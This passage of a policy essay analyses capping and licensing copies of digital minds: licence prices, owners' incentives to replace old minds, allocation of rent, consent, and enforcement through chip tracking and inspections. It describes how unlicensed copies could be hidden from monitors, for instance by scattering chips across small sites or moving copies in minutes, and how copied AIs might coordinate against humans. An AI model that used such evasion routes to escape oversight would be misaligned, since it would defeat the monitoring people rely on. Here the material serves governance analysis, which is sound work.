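| Yearly value of the last copy | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly price of a licence | $0 | $40,000 |
| Value of all the copies' work | $49.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Cost of running them | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| Value net of running costs | $40.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| Scarcity rent | $0 | $20 billion |

The cap costs the economy $8 billion a year. The 400,000 copies it prevents would each have produced up to $40,000 a year more than they cost to run, and $20,000 on average. The scarcity rent of $20 billion passes from the firms that use copies to whoever holds the licences, so it is not a further loss.

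The cap is worth having if each copy it prevents would have cost other people more than $20,000 a year, for example through lower wages or a greater risk of accidents. It is set at the best level if that cost is $40,000, the price of a licence. A looser cap of 700,000 would prevent half as many copies but lose only $2 billion in value, because it would prevent only the least valuable ones.

A fixed cap would become more expensive as technology improved. If better AI made every copy worth another $20,000 a year, the licence price would rise to $60,000 and the yearly loss to $18 billion. If instead the cost of running a copy fell from $10,000 to $1,000, the licence price would rise by the same $9,000, so firms using copies would save nothing. A government would probably have to raise the cap often. *AI 2040* lets production of robots and chips grow fourfold each year, though Rodriguez and Cox's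 summary mentions only one doubling.

Licences would also be worthless if computers were scarcer than licences. If there were only enough computers for 400,000 copies, firms would bid up the cost of running a copy to $60,000, and 100,000 licences would go unused. The owners of the computers would collect the scarcity rent. Growiec and colleagues similarly expect that in an economy where AI can do all essential work, almost all income would eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, because software is easy to copy and hardware is not. A cap on copies could change this only if it was tight enough to leave some computers idle or doing other work.

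Demand for licences could appear suddenly. Caviola and Saad report an argument that whoever creates the first digital minds will soon run thousands to millions of copies, because training a mind takes so much more computing than running one. The computers used for training would already be available to run the copies. If a government waited for the first digital mind before designing its licences, one company might already be running more copies than the cap would allow.

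### Why owners would replace old minds

Suppose an old mind does work worth $45,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run. Without a cap, its owner makes $35,000 a year by keeping it running. Under the cap of 500,000, the owner could stop the mind and rent out its licence for $40,000 a year. An old mind that nobody wanted to employ would be at even greater risk of being stopped. Without a cap, it could survive on $10,000 a year from any work or charity, but under the cap it would need $50,000.

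Even a mind that earned more than this could be replaced. If it earned $55,000 and a new edition could earn $70,000, its owner would gain $15,000 a year by transferring the licence to the new edition. Owners might often replace minds even without a cap, but an owner who was fond of the old mind could then buy a second computer and run both. With running licences, the owner would also need a second licence, which would cost four times as much as running the mind.

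Fung's coupons gave families a similar reason to want a relative dead, but most families love their relatives. A company with no such affection for its digital minds could replace 100,000 old ones in an afternoon.

It would help if a licence applied to one particular mind and lapsed when that mind stopped. The government could then sell a new licence to somebody else, which would keep the total steady. For this to make much difference, the licence would have to last as long as the mind. If it lasted only a year, the owner would have to pay another $40,000 the next year whichever mind they ran. If a lifetime licence cost $300,000, an owner would not pay that again to earn an extra $15,000 a year, and could not sell the old mind's licence. The owner would then have a reason to keep the old mind for as long as it earned more than $10,000.

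Society would lose some output, because old minds would occupy places that better workers could have filled. Owners would also try to evade the rule, for example by gradually updating an old mind until it became the new edition. Bostrom and Shulman suggest guarding against harmful changes to a mind by letting its earlier saved states see the effects of each change and then approve or veto it. This might protect an old mind from gradual replacement, unless its owner had designed it to approve of everything.

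The licence could instead belong to the mind itself. Its employer could dismiss the mind, but stopping it would not free a licence. Firms that could not make more copies would compete for the minds that already had licences, and pay could rise to about $50,000. A mind might then save enough to retire.

A mind that sold its own licence would be giving up its permission to go on running, and a mind designed to be compliant might agree to the sale. A licence that belonged to a mind should therefore be impossible to sell.

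*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises against giving AIs rights at present. It warns that property and voting rights could let their population outgrow ours, and that the harm would be irreversible. A cap on licences would address the fear about numbers if it worked, but the decision would still be hard to reverse, because a government could hardly take back 500,000 licences from minds that would have to stop without them. As a compromise, a human trustee could hold each licence on the mind's behalf. This would protect the mind from its owner and fit the paper's proposal that every AI agent should be linked to a legal entity with humans behind it.

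A simpler remedy is to charge for creating each new mind as well as requiring a running licence. If the new edition would earn $15,000 more each year and become obsolete after three years, replacing the old mind would bring in an extra $45,000. A $50,000 charge would make the replacement unprofitable. Officials would have to keep adjusting the charge, because a bigger improvement or a longer useful life would make replacement profitable again.

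Finally, the government could require owners to store every mind they stopped, so that it could start again if a licence became available. Bostrom and Shulman suggest it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of an AI's running budget on storage. In the example, that would be a cheap precaution, at $10 for each year the mind had run. But if owners replaced all 500,000 minds every year, five million would be in storage after ten years, and most of them might never run again. Licences that last as long as the mind offer better protection, because they remove most of the owner's reason to stop it.

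### Would the copies with the best lives get the licences?

A couple's bid for a birth permit partly reflects how much they want a child, and a wanted child is more likely to have loving parents. A firm's bid for a copy licence depends on profit. The firm would bid the same amount whether the copy enjoyed its work, hated it or felt nothing, unless this affected the copy's output.

A copy could even lose its licence because it is treated well. Hughes suggested a law requiring uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on personal enrichment that earns nothing. Suppose one firm does this voluntarily. Its copy could earn $70,000 a year by working all the time, but earns only $49,000 with the time off. Running the copy costs $10,000 a year and the licence costs another $40,000, so the firm would lose $1,000. A firm that gives its copy no time off can afford the licence, so its copy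 runs instead. Without a cap, the kinder firm would need no licence and would make $39,000 a year.

But if the law required every firm to give its copies the same time off, the cap would make good treatment easier to pay for. Suppose the law reduces the value of every copy's work by 30%. The 500,000th copy's work is then worth $35,000 instead of $50,000, and the licence price falls from $40,000 to $25,000, but all 500,000 copies still run. The economy loses $11.25 billion a year in output, and two-thirds of that loss is a reduction in the scarcity rent. Without a cap, the same law would reduce the number of copies from 900,000 to about 857,000.

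This partly answers Hanson's objection that better pay for uploads would prevent most of them from existing. Once a cap limits the number of copies, their conditions can improve without reducing that number, until the licence price reaches zero. A government that wanted both a cap and decent lives for copies should therefore set minimum standards before the bidding starts. Bostrom and Shulman would want minds to spend the overwhelming majority of their time above the point where experiences become bad overall. They would also try to avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would be glad to have been created. A firm that could not meet these standards should not be able to buy a licence at any price.

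The market would also favour copies that work for rich customers. A copy that amused one billionaire for $80,000 a year would outbid a copy that taught 500 poor children whose parents could pay $80 each. Lending money to firms would not help, because their customers still could not pay more. A market in birth permits has the same weakness, but in a market for copy licences the income that matters is that of the customers, who may never bid for a licence themselves.

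The $8 billion loss in the example leaves out the lives of the 400,000 missing copies. Hanson remarked that the uploads that a limit prevented from existing would be the poorest of all in money terms. The licence price does not show whether their lives would have been good or miserable, because firms would pay $40,000 either way.

### What counts as one copy?

The example assumes every copy runs at the same speed, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. They cite an estimate by Hanson that running a mind twice as fast would cost roughly twice as much, up to speeds well beyond a human's. At the prices in the example, ten ordinary copies would cost $500,000 a year, including their licences. One copy running ten times as fast could do a similar amount of work for $140,000, because it would need only one licence. Firms would switch to fast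 copies and the licence price would fall, but human workers would face as much competition as before.

A licence could instead cover one mind running at human speed, so that a mind ten times as fast would need ten. Fractions of a licence, like Boulding's deci-children, would then be useful for slow minds. A retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed would need a thousandth of a licence, which would cost $40 a year. Licensing by speed would suit a cap meant to protect wages but not one meant to protect elections, because a thousand slow minds on one licence might still have a thousand votes.

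Pausing causes a similar difficulty, because two minds could share a licence by running on alternate days. A cap of 500,000 licences could then support a million minds, each awake half the time.

Copies might also merge. Hughes imagined a single consciousness spread across many upload clones, so closely connected that they never developed separate identities. He thought a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. A licensing office would have to decide whether to count personalities or bodies. A company with a thousand connected copies would save almost $40 million a year if the office counted them as one mind.

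## Who should receive the copy licences, and who would end up with them?

In the example with a cap of 500,000 copies, the licences bring in $20 billion a year. How a government hands them out would mainly decide who collects this scarcity rent, and would usually make little difference to which copies run. A citizen with a licence but no computers would rent it to the highest-bidding firm, and a firm would do the same if another firm could earn more from the licence.

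Suppose the country has 100 million citizens, and ten firms of equal size run all the copies.

| Who receives the licences | Who gains the $20 billion a year |
|---|---|
| Every citizen, equally | $200 per citizen |
| Every citizen and every running copy, equally | $199 each |
| The ten firms, in proportion to the copies they already run | $2 billion per firm |
| The highest bidders at an auction | $20 billion to the government, or $200 per citizen if it shares the money equally |

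### Equal shares for citizens, or an auction

Each citizen's share would be a 200th of a licence, so the market would need a smaller unit than Boulding's deci-child. Citizens could rent out their shares for $200 a year. If they could also sell them, a share would fetch about $4,000 at an interest rate of 5%. People in debt would probably sell first, and after some years a few firms might own most of the licences, as happened with quotas in several fisheries. To prevent this, the government could let citizens rent out their shares but not sell them.

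For someone who has lost a $30,000 job to a copy, $200 is a trivial sum. The cap itself might help more, because the need for a licence raises the cost of a copy from $10,000 to $50,000 a year, and an employer would then rather hire a human for work worth $30,000.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs better than humans at everything might still hire humans for routine jobs, because the AIs' computing time could go to more valuable work. This works if AIs are short of something human workers do not need, such as specialised chips, but not if they are short of energy, which humans need to stay alive. A legal cap on copies would create the first kind of shortage.

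An auction followed by an equal dividend would give each citizen the same $200 with much less trading. But de la Croix and Gosseries remark that the effect of auctioning birth permits would depend largely on how the authority spent the money, and this also applies to copy licences. The $20 billion could pay a million displaced workers $20,000 each, or give everyone on Earth about $2.50. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing that companies use in high-stakes training runs. He suggests spending the auction revenue on auditors and infrastructure in countries that lack them. Spending copy-licence revenue abroad in a similar way would help people whose jobs were at risk but whose governments had no licences to sell.

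Whoever receives the rent also has a reason to keep licences scarce. If the government raised the cap from 500,000 to 700,000, the licence price would fall from $40,000 to $20,000 and the dividend from $200 to $140. The economy would gain $6 billion a year, before counting any harm from the extra copies. Citizens who noticed the smaller dividend but not the lower prices might still vote against it.

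### Free licences for the firms that copied first

Before the cap, the ten firms ran 900,000 copies, or 90,000 each. Bornstein and Bedi describe grandfathering as multiplying each firm's past total by the same fraction. Here the fraction is five ninths, so each firm receives 50,000 licences.

The firms have a reasonable case for compensation, since they may have bought their computers when copying was unrestricted. If they use the copies in their own businesses, the cap costs them $28 billion a year when they have to buy every licence, but $8 billion when the licences are free.

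The argument is much weaker if the firms hire the copies out. Without the cap, competition would have kept the yearly hire price close to the $10,000 running cost. Under the cap, the price rises to $50,000, so each firm makes an extra $2 billion a year at its customers' expense.

Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances for computing, partly because companies might otherwise move abroad. They also think it would be unfair to give a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, no more allowances than a small one. But free licences discourage a firm from leaving only if it would lose them when it left. Otherwise, it could rent them out for $2 billion a year and run its copies in another country.

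Firms that expected grandfathering could also manipulate it. Suppose one firm runs 10,000 extra copies for a year just to raise its count. Even if the extra copies do nothing useful, this costs only $100 million. The firm then has 100,000 of the 910,000 copies, which entitles it to almost 5,000 more licences, worth nearly $200 million every year.

De la Croix and Gosseries would prevent such tricks by using figures from a year before anyone had thought of the scheme. That is sensible for births, which change slowly. But if the number of copies grew tenfold in a year, an old base year would reward the firms that were leading then and give newer ones nothing.

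### Which results of the birth model still hold?

Grandfathering, which allocates permits according to past numbers, helped poor countries in de la Croix and Gosseries's model because those countries had the most births. The firms with the most copies would probably be those that could afford the most computers, so grandfathering copy licences would favour the richest firms.

Their other findings about rich and poor depend on poorer parents having more children, and on the time it takes to raise them. Being poor does not lead a firm to make more copies, and it gives up no working hours to make one.

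The model works only if raising a child takes some of the parents' time. Parents who spend nothing on schooling have 2.48 children each if a child takes 3.9% of their time. They would have 24.8 if a child took a tenth as much time, and they would want an unlimited number if a child took none.

In the simulation, a cap on births also raised incomes by freeing parents' time for work, but a cap on copying frees nobody's time and leaves the economy with fewer workers.

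Boulding's hope that the poor would sell permits to the rich is more plausible for copy licences than for birth permits, because many poor people want children but few would want to run a copy. If every citizen received an equal share of the licences, firms would be paying citizens at any licence price, whereas in the birth model the direction of payment between rich and poor depended on the price. However, the firms' customers would bear part of the cost, and some of them would be poor.

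### Equal shares for every mind

Including the copies would barely change anyone's income at first, since 100.5 million holders would each get about $199 a year. But a copy, unlike a human, needs a whole licence to stay alive, and that costs $40,000 a year. An equal share would cover less than 1% of the price. If the law treated the copy as property, its owner could also take the $199.

Owners could increase the number of holders without any new licences. If they divided each licence among 1,440 minds that took turns running for one minute a day, there would be 720 million digital minds, each share would fall to about $24, and humans would receive only 12% of the rent. The government could avoid this by paying each mind according to how long it ran.

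A licensing scheme would have to decide what counts as one mind. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" AI today is often a group of instances based on several models. Paying for each instance would encourage owners to split their AIs into more instances.

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether living the same conscious life many times is worth many times as much as living it once, or only about the same. If it is worth about the same, a thousand identical copies might deserve one share between them. Bostrom and Shulman, however, think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. In practice, copies with different jobs would soon stop being identical, which makes a single share for all of them hard to defend.

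A government could guarantee humans a fixed fraction of the rent from the licences, however many copies there were. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that existing humanity might keep 10% of all accessible natural resources and wealth. The same share of the licence rent would give each citizen $20 a year.

### Why Boulding's rule fails for copies

An equal-shares scheme divides a fixed number of licences. Boulding would instead issue a new allotment to every girl who grows up. This would keep births near replacement because each girl's allotment would lead to only about one daughter.

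Suppose a government gave each new copy one running licence in the same way. The copy would arrive with exactly the licence it needed, so the scheme would never prevent anyone from making it. If every mind copied itself once per round, the numbers would double each time:

| Rounds | Minds, each with a licence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion |

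The licensing office would have issued more than a billion licences without refusing a single copy.

Creation licences, which a mind uses up when it makes a copy, would slow the growth only if the allotment were very small. If each new mind received one licence, only the newest copy would have one left to use, so a single mind would have 30 copies after 30 rounds. If each received two, every generation would be twice as large as the last, and the thirtieth alone would contain more than a billion minds. Boulding's allotment of 2.2 would produce even faster growth, because every copy can make more copies, as if all children were girls.

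Alternatively, a copy could take its allotment from its maker's, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggested for votes, and Casal and Williams for a child's resources. The total number of licences would then stay fixed, but later copies would get smaller allotments because of their ancestors' decisions. If a mind started with one running licence, and it and all its descendants split their licences equally each time they copied themselves, each would have less than a billionth of a licence after 30 rounds, enough to run for about three hundredths of a second a year.

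### Copies that must buy permission from humans

A government could avoid all these problems by giving copies no licences, but this would create a class of minds that could reproduce only by buying permission from others.

A digital mind that earns $70,000 a year and is allowed to keep its pay would have $20,000 left after paying $50,000 for its own running costs and licence. If it wanted a copy as a companion that did no paid work, it would need another $50,000 a year. Most of that $50,000 would go to humans, who need no licence for their own children.

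Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, but not the right to reproduce, which the US Supreme Court has called a basic civil right for humans.

Salib and Goldstein's reason comes from a mathematical model of conflict in which humans and AIs can either attack each other or trade. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 but ends the game, while each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could have from an attack. Salib and Goldstein fear that peace might no longer be the better choice if AIs could multiply freely and coordinate with their own copies.

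A cap of, say, 500,000 copies would not prevent one mind from acquiring 400,000 licences for copies of itself. A government worried that these copies might coordinate would also have to limit how many copies of the same mind could run.

Salib and Goldstein judge these rights only by their effect on human safety, though they acknowledge that AI welfare may eventually matter too. Bostrom and Shulman want rules against discrimination so that digital minds do not become an abused lower caste, but they accept that reproduction may need separate rules.

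One defence of human privilege is that people owe more to members of their own community than to strangers. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this would not exclude digital minds who had joined the community as advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. Many of the licensed copies would do such jobs. The ease of copying is a better reason for treating digital minds differently, but it justifies only limiting their numbers, not giving humans all the money the limit produces.

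### Does a market in copies corrupt parenthood?

Sandel's worry that birth permits would corrupt parenthood hardly applies to a firm that copies workers, because the firm has no parental love to corrupt. A citizen who rents out a 200th of a licence also doesn't give up the chance of a child. If the copies have interests, the more serious problem is that firms are buying and selling minds, which they could do with or without a licence market.

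The worry applies again when a mind wants to copy itself out of attachment. Suppose it buys a licence from another mind that had also hoped to make a copy. The seller has accepted money to give up something like a child, much as in Sandel's example. The copy would remember buying the licence, whereas human parents might hide such a purchase from their child.

A mind that sells the running licence its copy is using stops somebody who already has memories and plans, whereas a couple who sell a birth permit give up a child who does not exist. The mind might have to sell if the yearly price rose, say from $40,000 to $60,000, and it could no longer afford the licence. Sandel's comparison with selling a child was too strong for birth permits, but it is much closer here. If nobody could take a licence from a running copy, this danger would disappear, and the market would deal only in licences for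 copies that did not yet exist.

### Who may consent to a copy?

A copy, like a child, cannot consent to its own creation. But an exact copy starts with its original's memories and values, so the original can predict the copy's attitude far better than parents can predict their child's. Before agreeing to be copied, the original could ask itself whether it would be content to wake up as the copy and do the copy's job.

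Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying alongside imprisonment and murder as things that could happen to digital minds unseen inside a computer. A firm should therefore need a mind's consent, as well as a licence, to copy it.

Consent becomes more complicated when many copies share the same past. Suppose a firm asks 1,000 of them to agree to further copying, and each independently has a 1% chance of agreeing. If one copy's agreement is enough, the firm is almost certain to get it. If all of them must agree, the firm will almost certainly fail, even if each has a 99% chance of agreeing. A majority vote would be a reasonable compromise.

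Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might hold some rights jointly. They also think the law may have to restrict a single copy's freedom to sell the valuable knowledge it contains, to preserve the incentive to develop such minds. The restriction would also protect the other copies. If a thousand of them earn their living from the same rare skill, a single copy that allows unlimited copying of itself could destroy the others' livelihoods.

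A firm could still design a mind that agreed to everything. Shulman and Bostrom note that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, because it has no natural default as a human baby does. So a mind's consent isn't worthless just because somebody designed its preferences. But because they were designed, a licensing office should look at how the copies would live as well as whether they agree.

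### Should a mind own its licence?

If each mind owned the licence it ran under, the copies could receive the rent, up to $40,000 a year each, and humans would receive none.

In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein give an economic argument for letting human-level AIs own property and sell their labour. Workers who keep what they earn have more reason to work hard, invent things and move to the jobs where they are most useful. The essay cites a finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%.

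A mind whose employer held its licence could not safely resign, because it might then have to stop running. If the mind held the licence itself, it could take another job.

But the comparison with serfs holds only if an AI has goals of its own to spend its pay on. A mind that wanted only to do its present job would work just as hard without wages. Giving it a licence might still protect it from being switched off, but would probably add little to the economy.

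Firms would also need a reason to create minds they did not own. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving firms a share of the minds' earnings. Suppose a firm buys a licence at auction, the licence belongs to the new mind, and the firm may take up to $25,000 a year from the mind's pay. Firms would bid no more than $25,000 a year for each licence. The auction would raise $12.5 billion, or $125 per citizen, and a mind earning $50,000 would keep $15,000 after its running costs.

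If the firm could take $40,000, the dividend would return to $200. The mind would have nothing left after its running costs, so its ownership of the licence would be little more than nominal. If copies have no interests, the smaller dividend would cost each citizen $75 a year without protecting anyone.

In their paper on human safety, Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would last on its own, because it benefits AIs but burdens humans, who could later withdraw it. They expect contract and property rights to be more durable, since both sides gain from trade. On this reasoning, a mind that worked and paid taxes would be fairly secure in its licence. A retired mind would be less secure, because a government could cancel its licence and resell it for $40,000 a year.

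## Could copy licences be enforced?

A running licence is worth $40,000 a year only if running a copy without one is difficult or risky. Nobody has designed a system for enforcing copy licences, so any judgement has to draw on plans for monitoring AI chips and on the debate about children born without a permit.

### Hidden births and hidden copies

| | Unlicensed child | Unlicensed copy |
|---|---|---|
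| Time needed | nine months | minutes |
| What gives it away | a pregnancy, then a child who needs doctors and a school | the chips and electricity it uses |
| Number made in one act | usually one | as many as the computers can run |
| Who might pay a fine | the parents | a person, a company with few assets, or a mind that copied itself |

The file from which a copy starts is almost impossible to find, because it can be stored on a disk like any other data. But running licences limit only running copies, which need computers, so officials would search for those computers.

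Enforcers might have to search for small data centres. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that computers equal to 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the work of about 7 million people, on tasks AI could already do in 2025. That is about 15 workers per chip, so a shipping container with 100 chips might hold 1,500 copies. The estimate is very rough, with a range from less than one worker per chip to more than 600. A method based on the computing power of the human brain would put only about 20 copies in the container.

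Such a container would be hard to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot a site with 10,000 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the site. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips needs only ordinary air conditioning, and its electricity use resembles that of millions of other businesses.

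Koopmanschap and Barten discuss treaties on dangerous AI development, which someone could break only with a large amount of computing power. A cap on copies is harder to police, since a single unlicensed copy breaks it. An owner could put one chip in each of 100 offices and still run all 1,500 copies. If minds could also run on home computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out, enforcers would have to search people's homes too.

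Chips already in use are a bigger problem than new chips, which are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million of the roughly 20 million AI chips worldwide may be unaccounted for. At 15 copies per chip, those could run 15 million copies, 30 times the cap of 500,000 in the earlier example.

Watching electricity use will also become less effective. Chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, the same power supply could run roughly ten times as many copies after five years.

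### What governments can monitor today

The most advanced plans are for checking where chips are. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It judges the cost feasible but warns of serious shortcomings.

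Chip smuggling shows how much officials can miss. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls.

The proposed American Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported chips. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told a congressman that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the world's AI chips.

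Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act, which Congress was still negotiating, makes inspections optional and describes them only as "periodic", so a firm might have time to move smuggled chips before inspectors arrived. Copies of a digital mind would be even easier to move. An owner could send them to another computer in minutes, so inspections would have to be continuous or a complete surprise.

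A location check also can't show whether a chip in the right building is running 15 licensed copies or 15 unlicensed ones. Existing reporting rules don't fill this gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how American and European rules have used the amount of computing that goes into training a model to decide when a company must report. A company could report training one model and then run a million copies of it.

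Electricity records could provide a rough check on the number of copies running. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, a bill in the US Senate, would make data-centre operators report their electricity use. A site using 10 megawatts might have 10,000 chips and run 150,000 copies. If its owner had licences for only 20,000, officials would have a reason to visit, though the chips might be doing other work.

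### How large would the fine have to be?

As with births, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine must exceed the licence price to deter unlicensed copying. If officials have a one in ten chance of finding an unlicensed copy each year, the fine must exceed $400,000 per copy for each year it runs. At a large data centre with permanent inspectors, the chance might be nine in ten, and a fine of $45,000 would be enough.

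If officials who found a copy could prove how long it had run, they could fine the owner for earlier years as well. A fine of about $86,000 for each year the copy had run would then be enough to deter an owner who planned to run the same copy for ten years. But the owner could delete the copy each January and start another from the same file, so that no copy ran for more than a year. The smaller fine would deter fewer owners and encourage some to delete minds.

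A fine also works only if the owner can pay it. Licences for the 1,500 copies in the container would cost $60 million a year, so with a one in ten chance of detection each year, the fine would have to exceed $600 million. A company with only $20 million to lose would lose $2 million a year on average and save $60 million on licences. Poor parents couldn't pay a large fine either, but an owner of copies can deliberately set up a company with few assets.

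The government could instead require a large deposit from anyone who buys enough chips to run many copies, or make the owner of the building that houses the chips share the fine. It could also cut the profits from illegal copying. If businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents, as *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, an unlicensed copy would find less paid work. This would not affect a copy whose owner kept it for private use.

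Minds that copy themselves might not respond to fines. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some groups of minds may be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, so threatening individual members would be useless. They suggest the law might have to penalise whoever created the minds.

### What should happen to a copy found running?

Suppose officials open the container and find 1,500 copies that have been running for a year. If the copies have no interests, officials can delete them as they would destroy counterfeit goods. But if the copies do have interests, deleting them may kill 1,500 minds that did nothing wrong, and no one in the debate about birth permits suggests killing an unlicensed child.

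A very new copy might lose less by being deleted than an older one would. After an hour, it differs from its original only by an hour of memories. Someone who thinks the two are the same person could compare deleting the copy to forgetting that hour. This comparison is much harder to defend once the copy has lived separately for a year.

If the copies keep running for the company that made them, the company profits from its crime. Officials could take them away and appoint a trustee to look after them. This is easier to defend than taking a baby from its parents, because the parents may be excellent, while a company that hid minds in a container may have no affection for them. A copy can also support itself sooner than a baby. If it does work worth $50,000 a year, it can cover its running costs and a licence.

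Unlicensed copies could be paused, which children cannot be. Bostrom and Shulman compare restarting an emulated human to waking someone from a coma, so a pause need not end a life. A few weeks in storage while a court found licences would do little harm. But if officials found 1,500 copies each year and only 500 licences became available for them, 10,000 minds would be waiting after ten years.

Making the maker of illegal copies buy licences for them would let the copies continue without breaking the cap, provided licences were available. Charging only the ordinary price would encourage companies to copy illegally and pay only if caught, so the maker should also pay a fine for the time the copies ran without licences. If the maker can't afford the licences, the copies' earnings or taxpayers would have to cover them, just as somebody must feed a child whose parents can't pay their fine. Keeping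 the copies paused until the maker paid would punish them for its crime, much as Chinese officials punished children for their parents' violations by refusing to register them.

Whether the authorities delete an unlicensed copy or license it would also affect detection. A hidden copy that could contact them would be an excellent witness, but it would have a strong reason to keep quiet if they were going to delete it. If the law promised it a licence and a new employer, it would have a reason to report its maker. Someone who wanted a copy to exist for its own sake could abuse this promise by making one and then reporting it, though the fine would still deter people who had money to lose.

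Bostrom and Shulman also suggest giving illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds. A party that secretly made 100,001 loyal copies would then gain little from them, and nobody would have to die. The rule would still treat the copies worse because of their maker's crime. It is easier to defend than refusing a child an education, because other voters would lose power if the copies could vote. But it should probably expire once the copies have developed their own views.

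### Inspectors that forget what they saw

Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run digital minds, including privately owned computers. This is partly to protect those minds, much as child-protection services protect children at home.

One proposal for preserving privacy is a digital inspector with full access to a computer. It would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the visit. This is an advantage over a human inspector, who cannot forget a trade secret on request. Anyone could read the digital inspector's source code to see how it worked. For copy licences, it might report only whether the computer was running more minds than its owner had licences for.

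The inspector still could not check a computer that nobody had told it about, and Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. The scheme might also need many inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least as large as the 100-chip container. If the inspectors were digital minds with interests, each might need a licence, and deleting them after every visit would create the kind of short lives that a licensing scheme should discourage.

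Bostrom and Shulman did not work out these details. Their list of propositions is an outline left over from an abandoned book, according to a reply to *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*.

One objection is that the inspection program would have to read almost everything on a computer to be sure that no mind was hidden there. On a home computer, this could include diaries and medical records. The program might also read the thoughts of the licensed minds, which is more intrusive than searching a house. Even if it deleted all this data afterwards, people would have to trust that the program running on their computer was the one whose code they had read.

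Access for inspectors could also let in criminals. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this objection to location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that checks that use timed signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is a reasonable defence of a signal that reveals only a chip's location, but not of an inspector with full access. A criminal who gained that access could steal or alter every mind on the machine.

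The most serious danger is the power this would give the state. A government could add banned political writing to the list of crimes the inspector reports, which would expose dissidents even if the inspector forgot everything else it saw. Bostrom and Shulman warn that AI could make despots harder to overthrow, and they want several groups in society to supervise AI security forces jointly. The same should apply to inspectors, and courts and opposition parties would need the power to send them into the government's own computers. Otherwise a government could secretly run a million loyal copies, probably without being fined.

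### Buying licences to offset illegal copies

Heer's remedy for unlicensed births was for the government to buy an equal number of permits and leave them unused. This could work for a few illegal copies. With a cap of 500,000, the cost would be as follows if illegal copies did the same kinds of work as legal ones:

| Illegal copies | Licences the government buys | Yearly cost | Legal copies left | Total running |
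|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,500 | $60 million | 498,500 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $4 billion | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | $20 billion | 0 | 500,000 |
| 600,000 | 500,000 | $20 billion | 0 | 600,000 |

Once illegal copies outnumber licences, the government has no licences left to buy. At 15 copies per chip, a single site with about 34,000 chips could run 500,000 illegal copies. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a concealed site of that size, though it would be difficult to hide.

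Offsets also do more harm with copies than with births, because most running licences are already in use. If an owner sells one of these to the government, a lawful copy has to stop to offset an illegal one.

The government could avoid this by keeping some licences in reserve from the beginning. If it issued only 450,000, it could give the other 50,000 to illegal copies as it found them. In the example, leaving the whole reserve unused would cost the economy about $2.1 billion a year.

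### When copying moves abroad

A baby born abroad adds to a country's population only if it comes to live there, but a copy running abroad can work for firms in that country over the internet. If a copy cost $50,000 a year in a country with a cap and $10,000 in a neighbouring country without one, firms would hire copies in the neighbouring country. The licence price would then collapse, much as the price of New York taxi medallions did when Uber arrived.

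The cap would then do little to protect wages. It could still limit how many copies voted or claimed benefits in the country that imposed it. To protect wages as well, the government could charge customers $40,000 a year for each foreign copy they used. But a foreign firm might send only the finished work, and the customer would not know whether one copy or fifty had done it.

The United States has tried to solve a similar problem with chips. In November 2026 the export-control agency BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator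 cannot avoid the limit just by splitting its computers between them.

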